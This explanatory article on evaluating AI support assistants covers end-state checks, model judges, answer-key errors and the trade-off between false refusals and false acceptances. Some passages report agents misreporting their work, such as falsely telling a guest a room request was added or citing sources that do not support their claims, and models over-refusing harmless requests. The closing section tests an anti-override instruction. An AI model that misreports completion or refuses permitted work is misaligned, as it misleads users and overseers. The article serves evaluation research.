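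In the latest pilot, 73% of users found the answers useful and 64% were satisfied, about the same as in the late 2023 test. The later survey had only 45 responses and a different group of users, so it could easily have missed a real improvement. Satisfaction also depends on more than accuracy. When the team showed 144 people answers at different speeds, they were more satisfied with faster answers.

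More than 7,800 people asked the assistant over 15,000 questions within weeks of its quiet release in March 2026. The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports the same level of performance as in the latest pilot but gives no new accuracy figure. In May, the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), a British body that helps people on low incomes with tax, ran a small check of its own using common tax questions. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) praises some answers but suggests that accuracy on tax was below 90%. For example, the assistant told someone giving a house to their sister that no capital gains tax would be due, when the gift may well be taxable. The official average covers all topics, so it could be correct even if the assistant is worse at tax.

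### Who bears the cost of finding failures

Anthropic's main objection to relying on results in use is that problems reach users before the team knows about them. Suppose a fault affects 1% of the shop's 100,000 conversations a month, and staff read 100 random conversations every two weeks. About 500 customers will have encountered the fault by the first review, and staff will still have a 37% chance of missing it. Some of those customers won't realise anything is wrong. The person giving away a house might not learn of the mistake until the tax bill arrives, and as LITRG points out, taxpayers remain responsible for following the rules.

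Anthropic recommends writing tests for planned abilities before the agent has them, because this forces a team to decide what it wants. Two engineers can read the same specification and expect different behaviour in unusual cases. Husain and Shankar generally advise against writing tests this early because teams waste effort on failures that never occur.

The two sides overlap in practice. Anthropic advises teams to build their first test set from 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, and it relied on feedback from employees and outside users for its own coding agent, Claude Code, before the agent had formal tests. Teams can also start Husain and Shankar's method before launch, using invented requests. The two sides disagree mainly about how much a team can usefully predict.

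A gradual release exposes fewer people to each new failure. GOV.UK Chat's app pilot involved 641 people, and several of the teams that Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed had released agents to their own staff first. The shop could also start with its own staff and then offer its assistant to 5% of customers. It should expect new failures at that point, because staff know the returns policy and don't write like customers.

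Even a small release is too late to start testing for the worst failures. The shop knows before release that a refund must never go to the wrong customer. Husain and Shankar accept early tests for rules this specific, and an end-state check can enforce this one before any customer uses the application.

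## Who or what can decide that a task is complete

An end-state check can show that a refund went to the right customer, but not whether a reply about opened headphones was any help. A 90% target, an expected cost, a pass^8 score and a count of failures all depend on a verdict for each conversation. The shop has four possible sources for that verdict:

| Source | What it covers | What it can miss |
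|---|---|---|
| End-state check | The records after the conversation | What the assistant told the customer |
| Model judge with written criteria | The reply, and any evidence the shop supplies | Wrong changes to records; plausible false claims |
| Expert review | The reply, the records and the policy | Everything outside a small sample |
| The customer's own signals | Complaints, thanks, repeat contacts | Errors the customer hasn't noticed or benefits from |

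Customers know best what they wanted, but they may learn too late that they didn't get it. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes an AI travel agent that tells a guest it has added a quiet-room request to a hotel booking. The booking's field for special requests is still empty, and the guest finds out at check-in. An expert or a model judge who read only the transcript would probably pass the conversation. Fin's rule for assumed resolutions would also count it as resolved, since the guest left without asking for more help. Customers are also unlikely to complain about a wrong result that they're happy with, such as a refund that the shop's policy forbids.

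### How an end-state check works

Microsoft built ThinkingBox, the test environment that Li and colleagues describe, to catch failures like the missing room request. Its benchmark has 507 tasks set in five fictional businesses: an online retailer, a hotel group, a car insurer, a bank's internal IT desk, and a consultancy's IT and HR desk.

Each task starts from a fixed set of records, which the agent can change only through the task's tools. GPT-5.4-mini plays the user, who supplies details such as a booking reference only when the agent asks. After the conversation, a program compares the whole database with the state the task requires. In the quiet-room task, the request must be on the booking and the support ticket must be closed with the right resolution code. If a task has several checks, the agent must pass all of them.

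The program doesn't check the order of the agent's actions. Microsoft points out that an agent might read the ticket first, skip a redundant look-up or retry one that failed, and still do the job properly. A test that required one fixed sequence would reject all of these runs.

Comparing the whole database matters because agents often change things they should have left alone. Li and colleagues found unwanted changes in 43% of failed runs. If the shop's program checked only that a refund existed, it would pass an assistant that issued the refund and also cancelled the customer's other order.

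Reviewers also confirmed that an agent that does nothing fails the checks for each task. The shop can get the same protection by requiring its assistant to log every refund it declines, so that even a correct refusal changes a record.

An exact comparison can be too strict. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) notes that an agent that makes the correct decision still fails if it records the decision with nonstandard field values. Suppose the shop's assistant refunds a broken lamp but gives the reason as "broken" instead of "damaged". That is a real failure if the warehouse system uses that reason to decide what happens to the lamp. If nobody uses the field, the shop should leave it out of the comparison.

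### The ThinkingBox results

Li and colleagues ran 18 models 20 times on every task. Four of them show how differently models can behave:

| Model | Success on single attempts | Tasks passed on all 20 runs | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 (47.5%) | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 (25.2%) | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 (45.6%) | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 (13.4%) | 31 |

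Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 had almost the same success rate on single attempts, but Opus 5 had nearly twice as many tasks that it passed on every attempt. GPT-5.4 had fewer tasks that it never passed. Opus 5 is therefore closer to Steady in the shop's earlier choice, and GPT-5.4 is closer to Erratic. The simulated user's wording also varied between runs, so these figures reflect consistency across both repeats and rewordings.

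The counts in the table are more reliable than most of the published pass^20 figures, which are estimated by raising each task's success rate to the power of 20. That method gives GPT-5.4 a score of 30.6%, although it passed only 25.2% of tasks on all 20 runs.

Results also varied widely between businesses. Opus 5 succeeded on 81% of single attempts in retail but only 50% in hotel booking, where GPT-5.4 reached 68%.

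None of the 18 models reached 90% under this standard in any of the five businesses. The highest score was Kimi-K3's 82% in retail. Opus 5 would have met QAwerk's general threshold of 70% for multi-step tasks in retail and, barely, at the bank's IT desk, but not in the other three businesses. GPT-6 Astra is among the newest models tested. The tables don't include Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, so they don't show how close the best current models come to 90%.

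The scores also don't show that an ordinary shop couldn't reach 90%. Li and colleagues based the tasks on confidential support cases, which they rewrote with invented records, and they don't claim that the mix represents any company's requests. Many tasks deliberately withhold information or involve awkward policy conditions, whereas a real shop also gets many customers who only want to know where their parcel is.

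### Four types of failure

Li and colleagues sorted the failed runs into four types. The shares below are averages over 14 models:

| Failure type | What went wrong | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Tool usage | A tool returned an error or a look-up found nothing, and the agent didn't recover | 79.9% |
| Wrong state update | The agent changed the records, but the result was wrong | 10.3% |
| Incomplete user resolution | The agent tried to act, but its reply was incomplete or contradictory, or it left a question open | 7.0% |
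| No state-changing action | The agent looked things up but never made the required change | 2.9% |

In one tool usage failure, a bank employee with read-only access to an internal system asks for permission to make changes. Under the bank's policy, the agent should handle this as a new access request. The agent tries to grant the permission directly, and the tool returns an error because the employee already has access. The agent doesn't recover, so the run fails.

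Tool usage accounts for 96% of Opus 5's failures and 97% of GPT-6 Astra's, partly because a program assigned each run to the first type that fitted, starting with tool usage. A run with both an unresolved tool error and a wrong refund therefore counts only as a tool usage failure. The shop can use the four types to decide which transcripts to read first, but it would need to read them to find the cause.

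### Why a clean ending is poor evidence

A team without end-state checks might treat a conversation as complete if the assistant finished politely and its tool calls went through. Li and colleagues tested how well such signs work, using 121,680 runs by 12 models. The end-state checks had failed 79,853 of these runs. Among the failures:

- 85% ended cleanly, with a final reply that marked the task as done and asked no question.
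- 81% ended cleanly and included a call to a tool that changes records.
- 67% met both conditions and had no explicit error in the last tool response.

These percentages describe only the failures. If all the successful runs also ended cleanly, a grader that passed every clean ending would pass 90% of runs, while the end-state checks passed 34%. Whether the same runs meet a 90% target could therefore depend on the grader.

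The gap is this large partly because many of the 12 models were weak, and it would be smaller for a model that failed less often. But the shop can't know in advance how often its assistant fails, so it can't use clean endings to measure the failure rate.

For a similar reason, a successful tool call is weak evidence that a task is complete. It shows only that the tool accepted the request. If the shop's assistant refunds the wrong order, the payment system will still report success.

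### What the records leave out

For 477 of the 507 ThinkingBox tasks, the verdict depends only on the records, so an agent could issue a refund, tell the customer it had refused, and still pass. Li and colleagues accept this limitation because grading every reply with a model would make the verdicts less stable.

The other 30 tasks add a narrow yes-or-no question for a model judge. In the quiet-room task, the judge checks whether the reply tells the guest that the preference is subject to availability. This would be hard to check with a program because it can be worded in many ways. The judge is also less likely to err on such a question than on a general request to rate the reply.

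Li and colleagues also excluded tasks with more than one defensible outcome, because each task needs a single correct final state. The shop can't exclude such requests, such as the return that the courier delivered a day late, where a refund and a handover might both be acceptable. Many of the shop's other conversations, such as questions about delivery times or opened headphones, require no change to the records, so a person or a model judge has to assess the reply.

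### Written criteria and a model judge

Written criteria can allow for several acceptable results. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 77 everyday tasks, such as finding a studio to rent or choosing a bag for under $75. For each task, at least three people agreed on the conditions that any acceptable answer must meet, rather than writing a correct answer. The tasks had an average of 7.6 conditions each. For the studio, one condition is that the agent has calculated the monthly cost correctly and kept it under the limit.

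A program checks the arithmetic and the format of the files. GPT-5.4 then opens the web pages the agent cites and checks whether they support the agent's claims. Finally, it uses these findings to score each part of the result from 1 to 5 against written descriptions. A task passes if its overall score is at least 85% and no part scores below 3. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for the highest pass rate, at 54.5%.

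Opening the cited pages matters because the best models' mistakes are hard to spot from the reply alone. Their most common research fault was making a claim that the source did not fully support. When a bookstore asked for sourced ways to expand its newsletter, Opus 5.5 proposed referral rewards ranging from a public mention to store credit, but the page it cited supported only the public mention. The shop's assistant made the same kind of mistake when it said the two-year repair promise covered a kettle that the customer had opened. A judge is more likely to catch this if the shop gives it the warranty terms and asks whether they support each claim.

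The grading procedure had a large effect on the score. Huang and colleagues graded 50 saved runs in three ways. The average score was 61% when the judge used one general prompt for all tasks, 67% when it used only the written descriptions for each task, and 50% under the full procedure. Repeated scores varied least under the full procedure.

A verdict can also go out of date. Huang and colleagues graded one set of results immediately, then again after 20 and 30 days. The average score fell from 69% to 63% and then 61%, because prices and other details on the cited pages had changed. Similarly, when the shop changes its returns policy, a reply that was right may become wrong, and a test case written before the change may penalise the correct reply.

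### How well judges agree with people

A shop might check its model judge by counting how often the judge agrees with staff, but that figure can be high by chance. If two graders each pass a random 90% of replies, they will agree on about 82% of them without reading any. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

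The two random graders would have a kappa of 0, and perfect agreement gives 1. Huang and colleagues used kappa to compare GPT-5.4 with two people:

| What they graded | Judge and people | Between the two people |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a cited page supports a claim (90 cases) | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Quality of part of a result (72 cases) | 0.63 | 0.64 |

GPT-5.4 was somewhat worse than a second person at checking sources. When grading quality, it agreed with the people about as well as they agreed with each other. That is a good result for GPT-5.4, but it also shows how much two careful people can differ when they apply the same written descriptions, so having an expert grade every conversation would not remove the disagreement.

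Model judges can do badly when they look for something rare. Li and colleagues had two models check 19,390 of the simulated user's messages for contradictions and for important claims that the task didn't support. The models flagged 6.3% of them. Two people reviewed 60 flagged messages and 60 cleared ones, and agreed with every clearance but only about half of the flags. Because real faults were rare, even a low rate of false alarms produced about as many false flags as true ones. If the shop used a judge like this to count invented policies, it might report about twice the real number.

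*Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 models as judges and placed 27 in its top tier for agreement with people. It warns that correlation alone is not enough to validate a judge. A judge that scores every reply one point higher than the staff do correlates perfectly with them, yet passes replies they would fail. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), the choice of scale changed how closely models agreed with people, and a scale from 0 to 5 worked best overall. In *AgentJudgeBench*, which tested judges on agents' tool calls, structured criteria improved agreement by up to 6.5 percentage points, though not for every pairing of judge and agent. Having the judge reason step by step made almost no difference.

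If the shop changes its judge's model, criteria or scale between two versions of its assistant, it should therefore grade the old conversations again.

### Errors in the answer key

End-state checks and written criteria both depend on people having worked out the right result for each task. Holistic Agent Leaderboard lists the faults that led to the exclusion of 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. Some answer keys had the wrong passenger details. Others contradicted the airline's policy, for example by requiring the agent to cancel a flight that the policy didn't allow it to cancel. Some tasks were ambiguous, and others were impossible because they involved dates in the past.

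An agent that follows the policy will fail a task whose key contradicts the policy. If all 24 faulty tasks had this flaw, a perfect agent would have scored 52%. The real effect was probably smaller, but a score from the full set could depend as much on the key as on the agent. Programming benchmarks have the same problem. When OpenAI audited part of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of bug-fixing tasks, it found that many of the tests rejected correct solutions.

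Even a few errors in the answer keys matter when a score is close to its target. Suppose the shop's assistant is right in 94% of cases, but 5% of the answer keys would mark a correct result as a failure. The assistant will score about 89% and miss a 90% target.

The UIUC Kang Lab scores benchmarks on "outcome validity", meaning whether the grading correctly shows that an agent has solved the task. It gave τ-bench 50 out of 100 and GAIA 100. *ShellBench* (2026) found that only seven of 26 other benchmarks reported having at least two people check every task. ShellBench itself kept a finished task only if two senior reviewers independently accepted it.

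The shop can do something similar by asking a second member of staff to work out each test case without seeing the answer key. It should also read the transcripts of cases that every version of its assistant fails. Li and colleagues used transcripts to find faulty tasks, but they revised a task only if the transcript showed a defect in the task or its grading. Without that rule, a team could raise its assistant's score by removing the cases it fails.

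### Stricter standards, lower scores

Even a faultless grader has to apply some standard, and a stricter standard can lower the score considerably. Cognition, which makes a coding agent, grades AI-written software changes on whether the project's maintainers would accept them. This is stricter than checking whether the program works, since a maintainer may reject a working change because it is badly designed.

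Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) raised the requirements for correctness, design and thoroughness. Scores fell for every model in its comparison:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |

The stricter standard explains only part of the drop, because Cognition also chose larger tasks, whose reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average. The 45.5% score is also not the share of changes that maintainers would accept, because changes can earn partial credit. A change that fails an essential requirement scores zero, and any other change gets a weighted score. In Anthropic's comparison of November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest on the new version, at 49.1%.

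This kind of expert standard takes a long time to write. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task in the original version. A shop couldn't justify that much work for a question about headphones, but it might for the rules on refunds.

The Remote Labor Index, introduced in October 2025, gives agents real freelance projects and counts a success when evaluators judge the result to be at least as good as a professional's. At first, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

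A 90% target would be hard to interpret on such a test. If evaluators compared two equally skilled professionals, each would win or tie between 50% and 100% of the time, depending on how often the evaluators called a tie. An agent that scored 60% might therefore be as good as the professionals, or worse.

The shop could apply any of these standards to the same refund conversation. It could ask whether the records are right, whether a supervisor would have sent the reply unchanged, or whether the reply is at least as good as one from experienced staff. An assistant might well score above 90% on the records and far lower on the supervisor's test.

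### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

If a model judge makes mistakes at a known rate, the shop can correct its overall score. It needs two figures. Sensitivity is the share of good results that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad results that the judge fails. The judge passes some good results and some bad ones, so

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

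Rearranging gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) traces this correction to a 1978 method for using an imperfect test to estimate how common a condition is.

Suppose the judge passes 90% of the shop's conversations, with a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 50%. The true completion rate is

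(0.90 + 0.50 − 1) ÷ (0.98 + 0.50 − 1) = 0.40 ÷ 0.48 = 83%

Of 600 conversations, 500 are good and 100 are bad. The judge passes 490 of the good ones and 50 of the bad ones, for a total of 540, or 90%. If the shop's true rate were 90%, this judge would pass about 93%.

An imperfect judge can also make an assistant look worse than it is. Lee and colleagues show that whether a judge overstates or understates the success rate depends on the true rate. The judge in the example overstates any true rate below about 96%. A stricter judge, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, would give an assistant with a true rate of 95% an observed rate of only 86%. A fixed target of 90% would then wrongly block the release.

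The shop estimates sensitivity and specificity by having staff grade a sample of conversations that the judge has also graded. Specificity is usually harder to estimate, because a good assistant produces few bad results. If staff grade 100 random conversations, only about 17 will be bad, which is too few to distinguish a specificity of 50% from one of 30% or 70%. With an observed rate of 90%, the true rate would be 71% if specificity were 30%, and 88% if it were 70%.

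The shop can reduce this uncertainty by grading more bad conversations. The graded sample doesn't need the same share of failures as the test set, because staff calculate sensitivity only from good conversations and specificity only from bad ones. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten of each, then choosing the numbers that give the narrowest range for the final estimate. The added failures should resemble those in the test set. If they are unusually obvious, the judge will catch more of them and staff will overestimate its specificity.

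Comparisons between two versions of an assistant can mislead if the judge is better at spotting one version's mistakes. Suppose version A has an observed rate of 90% and version B has 88%. The judge's sensitivity is 98% for both, but its specificity is 50% for A, whose wrong answers sound convincing, and 80% for B. The corrected rates are 83% for A and 87% for B, so the better version has the lower observed score. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises against sharing one set of error rates between models without a good reason. It also recommends reporting whether a score is corrected, how many human-graded examples the correction used, and how uncertain the result is.

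The correction treats the human grades as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that people either agree or have a set procedure for settling disagreements. If one of the shop's managers accepts a partial answer about the kettle warranty and another insists on a handover, the judge's sensitivity and specificity will depend on which manager did the grading, and so will the corrected completion rate.

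## Whether fewer false acceptances must mean more false refusals

The quickest way for the shop to lower its false acceptance rate is to make the assistant decline more often. An assistant that declines every request has a false acceptance rate of zero, so the shop could meet a limit on false acceptances alone with an assistant that helps nobody. Making an assistant more cautious usually means that it also declines some requests it should answer, but a better assistant can make fewer mistakes of both kinds. To tell whether the assistant is better or only more cautious, the shop has to measure its refusal rates on requests it should decline and on requests it should answer, using examples of the two that are hard to tell apart.

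### Building the two test sets

One test set contains requests that the assistant should decline. The other contains look-alikes, which resemble those requests in topic or wording but deserve an answer. The simplest method is to write them in pairs:

| Should decline | Should answer |
|---|---|
| How long do I have to return a lamp from a partner seller? | How long do I have to return a lamp I bought from you? |
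| Change the delivery address on my sister's order. | Change the delivery address on my order to my sister's. |
| Help me complain to my landlord about a broken heater. | Help me complain about the broken heater you sent me. |

An assistant that reacts only to the words "sister" or "broken heater" will get one request in each pair wrong.

López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, built such pairs for an assistant that should answer questions about politics but refuse to write propaganda or targeted persuasion. For each manipulative request, a program generated a paraphrase, which the assistant should also refuse, and a harmless request on the same topic. They tested models on 1,539 pairs made from a separate collection of requests.

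Pairs can contain accidental clues. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote groups of three biology requests that set the same protein-design task for a harmless, a borderline and a potentially dangerous target. (Their benchmark, *RefusalBench*, is unrelated to the one of the same name by Muhamed and colleagues.) They checked that the three kinds of request had similar lengths and that no technical keyword appeared in only one kind. The shop should do the same, because if all its requests that should be declined are long, an assistant could score well by declining long messages.

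How closely the out-of-scope requests resemble the in-scope ones also matters. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) gave models instructions for 21 specialised assistants, such as a bank helper, and then asked them general exam questions. An algebra question should be much easier for a bank's assistant to recognise as off-topic than a question about partner sellers would be for the shop's assistant. A low false acceptance rate on clearly unrelated requests is therefore weak evidence that the rate will be low on closely related ones.

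Which of two models refuses more often can depend on the choice of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as "How do I kill a Python process?" Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested models on two collections of such requests, OR-Bench and XSTest. Llama-3-8B refused a larger share than Teuken-7B on OR-Bench (11.1% against 4.6%) but a smaller share on XSTest (4.2% against 11.1%).

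Finally, the shop has to define what counts as a refusal. In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026), the judge counts a reply as declining if it makes assumptions or points out a problem with the question, so some useful answers would count as refusals. The shop should also hide the correct label from its judge. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) shows that the official judging instructions for AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark of unanswerable questions, include this label. A judge that is told the model should have declined may read a doubtful reply as a refusal.

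### A model that passes the limit by declining too much

Muhamed and colleagues damaged questions or their source texts in 176 ways, covering six kinds of defect: ambiguity, contradiction, missing information, a false premise, the wrong level of detail, and a request for an opinion or prediction that the facts can't settle. They used three degrees of damage, and the look-alikes come from the mildest.

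The first test started with 100 questions that all the leading models tested could answer from a single document, so any later failure was probably due to the damage. These questions produced 1,600 test cases, and another 100 questions, each with several documents, produced 1,506 for the second test. A person who checked 180 cases from each test accepted 93% from the first and 88% from the second.

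In a test of more than 30 models, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused when given one document, which would have met Rotascale's limit of 5%. But it also refused over 60% of the questions it should have answered.

Claude Sonnet 4 had the best refusal accuracy with one document, at 73.0%, and DeepSeek-R1 had the best with several, at 47.4%. To score, a model also had to identify the right kind of defect, which GPT-4o did only 54.1% of the time, so the failures could include refusals that gave the wrong reason. The reason matters to a customer, because "we don't have that information" and "which order do you mean?" call for different next steps.

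These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer results vary with the difficulty of the test. In *OffTopicEval*, GPT-5 declined 98.4% of exam questions far outside its remit and answered 99.0% of the requests within it, so both its error rates were below 2%. *EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used a much harder test, in which the documents were on the right topic but didn't contain enough to answer the question. The best of 13 models, Claude Opus 4.5, declined 42.7% of 227 such questions. The main results don't include a false refusal rate, so it's unclear whether Opus 4.5 judged well or was just more cautious than the other models.

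A newer version of a model can also be worse at telling requests apart. Weidener and colleagues scored 19 models with Youden's J:

J = share of due refusals made − share of needless refusals = 1 − false acceptance rate − false refusal rate

A perfect model has a J of 1, and a model that declines everything has a J of 0. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, but ranked seventh by how often it refused. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than earlier versions', and it was no better at detecting the potentially dangerous requests. Weidener and colleagues suspect that the way Anthropic serves its models, rather than the models themselves, causes many of the refusals. Whether a model should refuse is also debatable here, because a legitimate researcher may need help with a dangerous protein. Even so, the shop should measure both rates again whenever its supplier changes the model or the filters around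 it.

### Three tests with three different correlations

If fewer false acceptances always meant more false refusals, models with a low rate of one error should have a high rate of the other. Published comparisons disagree about whether they do:

| Test | Errors compared | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Muhamed and colleagues, one document | Missed refusals and false refusals | −0.78 |
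| Al Hasan and Biswas | Harmful compliance and false refusals | −0.03 |
| Asif and colleagues | Prohibited actions and false refusals | +0.94 |

*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as agents with tools, mostly under attack by a simulated user. The results were nearly the opposite of the negative correlation that a trade-off between false acceptances and false refusals would produce. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest rates of both errors, with 2% for prohibited actions and 7% for needless refusals. Mistral Large 3 had the highest, with 58% and 33%.

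Al Hasan and Biswas audited 21 open models, collecting more than 7 million replies. They found almost no relationship and concluded that the two errors "do not trade off in any predictable way". On OR-Bench, their models covered nearly every combination:

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
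| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

The near-zero correlation is fragile. Leaving out one outlier, Airavata-7B, changes the correlation on OR-Bench to about −0.38, although with so few models that could still be chance. Harmful compliance was also measured unreliably. Two model judges agreed closely on which models refused too much (correlation 0.99) but not on which ones complied with harmful requests (0.36), and random measurement error tends to pull a correlation towards zero.

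Even a reliable correlation of zero across different models would not rule out a trade-off within a single model. The shop can use the correlation to choose between Qwen and Llama, but before making its existing assistant more cautious, it needs to know whether that change would increase the assistant's false refusals.

### The trade-off curve

Suppose the shop's assistant gives every request a confidence score and answers only when the score is above a threshold. Then

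false acceptance rate = share of requests to decline that score above the threshold

false refusal rate = share of requests to answer that score at or below the threshold

For a given set of scores, raising the threshold never increases the false acceptance rate and never reduces the false refusal rate. The size of the trade-off depends on how much the scores of requests that should be answered overlap with the scores of those that should be declined. If every request in the first group scored higher than every request in the second, a threshold between the groups would make both rates zero.

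Suppose the scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread. The averages of the two groups are two standard deviations apart with the present assistant and three apart with an improved one.

| False acceptance rate | False refusals, present assistant | False refusals, improved assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12% | 2% |
| 5% | 36% | 9% |
| 1% | 63% | 25% |

On a graph with false acceptances along the bottom and false refusals up the side, an assistant that declines everything is at the top left, and one that answers everything is at the bottom right. Declining at random puts an assistant on the straight line between these corners. The present assistant's curve connects the same corners but lies below the line, and changing the threshold moves the assistant along that curve. The improved assistant is better at telling the groups apart, so its whole curve is closer to the bottom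 left corner, where both rates are zero.

The improved assistant at a 5% false acceptance rate makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than the present one at 20%. But if the shop keeps the present assistant and only raises its threshold to cut false acceptances to 5%, false refusals triple from 12% to 36%.

The curve also explains the three correlations. Models that are about equally good at telling which requests to refuse, but differ in caution, sit at different points on similar curves, so the correlation between their two error rates is negative. If the models differ mainly in ability, the better ones have lower rates of both errors, and the correlation is positive. If they differ in both caution and ability, the correlation can be near zero, even if every model faces a trade-off.

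### Whether training moves the curve

In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) produced both kinds of movement in one experiment. They trained small Qwen models to solve mathematics problems or say "I don't know". A model earned 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one, and c, a value between 0 and 1, for saying "I don't know". Each problem came with a sentence that set the level of caution, from always attempting an answer to avoiding guesses, and c increased with that level.

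On problems from a US mathematics competition, the most cautious sentence reduced wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%, while right answers fell by 3.1 percentage points. The model avoided about 23 wrong answers for each right one it lost. After 800 training steps, it got more problems right at any given error rate than it had after 200 or 400.

Training can also produce an assistant that declines everything. When Arora and colleagues used a standard method with c set at 0.4, one model ended up declining every training problem. A model that almost always declines rarely tries anything else, so it gets almost no feedback that could change its behaviour. They solved this by maximising a different quantity:

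(1 − c) × log(chance of success) + c × log(1 − chance of error)

The logarithm falls without limit as the chance of success approaches zero, so training keeps pushing the model to attempt some problems. With the same c, this version solved 21% of the training problems and declined 58%.

Arora and colleagues then tested the mathematics-trained model on AbstentionBench, whose 20 collections mix answerable and unanswerable questions on subjects such as history and medicine. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of its refusals that were correct with the share of unanswerable questions it refused, rose from 0.47 at a low level of caution to 0.68 at the highest. This is only weak evidence of better judgement, because 44.7% of the questions in their sample were unanswerable, and a model that refused every question would score 0.62 on the pooled questions. Separate error rates would show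 that such a model also refused every answerable question.

The choice of training examples can make a large difference. López-Ávila and colleagues first trained Qwen3-8B only on refusals. Its refusals of requests for political manipulation rose from 9% to 85%, but its refusals of the harmless requests in XSTest also rose, from 2% to 74%. Adding pairs of harmful and harmless requests to the training data reduced false refusals on their test pairs from 32.9% to 4.2%, but raised false acceptances from 8.1% to 12.3%.

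The fall in false refusals to 4.2% suggests that the curve itself improved, although a move along the same curve is possible in principle because false acceptances rose. If the scores followed the bell curves in the earlier example, raising false acceptances from 8.1% to 12.3% would have reduced false refusals only to about 25%. A team that looked only at false acceptances would have rejected the change.

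Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, found that the wording of the refusals in the training data matters too. Such refusals usually begin with a stock apology, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", followed by a reason. Kim and Kim trained models on the same 256 unsafe requests with different versions of the refusal. For Llama-3.1-8B, the results on two sets of harmful requests and two sets of look-alikes were:

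| Refusals in the training data | Harmful requests carried out | Look-alikes refused |
|---|---|---|
| Apology and reason | 2% and 2% | 61% and 59% |
| Reason only | 2% and 6% | 29% and 40% |
| Reason that names the request | 4% and 5% | 20% and 28% |

Removing the apology more than halved false refusals on one set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, without increasing harmful compliance on the first harmful set. This suggests a better trade-off between the two kinds of error. But harmful compliance rose from 2% to 6% on the second harmful set, which suggests that the model also became somewhat less cautious.

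Kim and Kim think that the repeated apology teaches models to react to alarming words. To test this, they included the apology only when a training request contained a particular word. When that word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless questions containing it, such as where to shoot a good photo, down from 88%. The rate hardly changed for questions with four other alarming words, apart from a drop for "money".

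Muhamed and colleagues found that preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies, can improve both refusals and answers. In tests on OLMo, a family of open models, it raised refusal accuracy at every size tested and answer accuracy at every size but one, compared with training on examples alone.

### Dangerous requests and requests outside the remit

Much of this evidence concerns dangerous requests, and it may not apply to a shop that mainly needs its assistant to stay within its remit. A model that rarely carries out harmful requests can still answer many off-topic ones. In the audit by Al Hasan and Biswas, Llama-3.1-8B carried out 0.5% of the harmful requests in OR-Bench. When Lei, Gumma and colleagues told the same model to act as a specialised assistant and decline other topics, it still answered about 75% of the off-topic exam questions.

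Developers train models to recognise danger in general, and a dangerous request often contains some sign of it. A question about returning a partner seller's lamp contains no such sign, so the assistant has to compare it with the shop's documents. Clear instructions may not be enough to make it refuse correctly. Miao and colleagues tested 13 models on questions with and without explicit rules for handling gaps or conflicts in the documents, and the rules were associated with significantly more correct refusals in only 2 of the models.

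Kim and Kim's advice on apologies may therefore do little for the shop, since they tested only dangerous requests and harmless requests that resemble them. The paired examples of López-Ávila and colleagues are more promising, because they teach a boundary that a particular deployment needs. However, the wording of a request for propaganda usually reveals its purpose, whereas the wording of a customer's request doesn't show whether the shop's documents cover it.

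### What to report beside a limit of 5%

Lei, Gumma and colleagues tried adding one instruction after each user's message, telling the model to disregard the text above and return to its original instructions. The results for four models show how little a limit on false acceptances reveals:

| Model | False acceptances before | After | False refusals before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 (30B) | 18.1% | 0.2% | 15.4% | 13.8% |
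| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 30.3% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Gemma-3 (27B) | 5.8% | 2.6% | 26.3% | 62.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1.1% | 0% | 3.3% | 43.4% |

With the extra instruction, all four models meet the 5% limit. Qwen improved on both measures, and Llama lost very little. Gemma and Gemini became far less useful, and Gemini already met the limit without the instruction.

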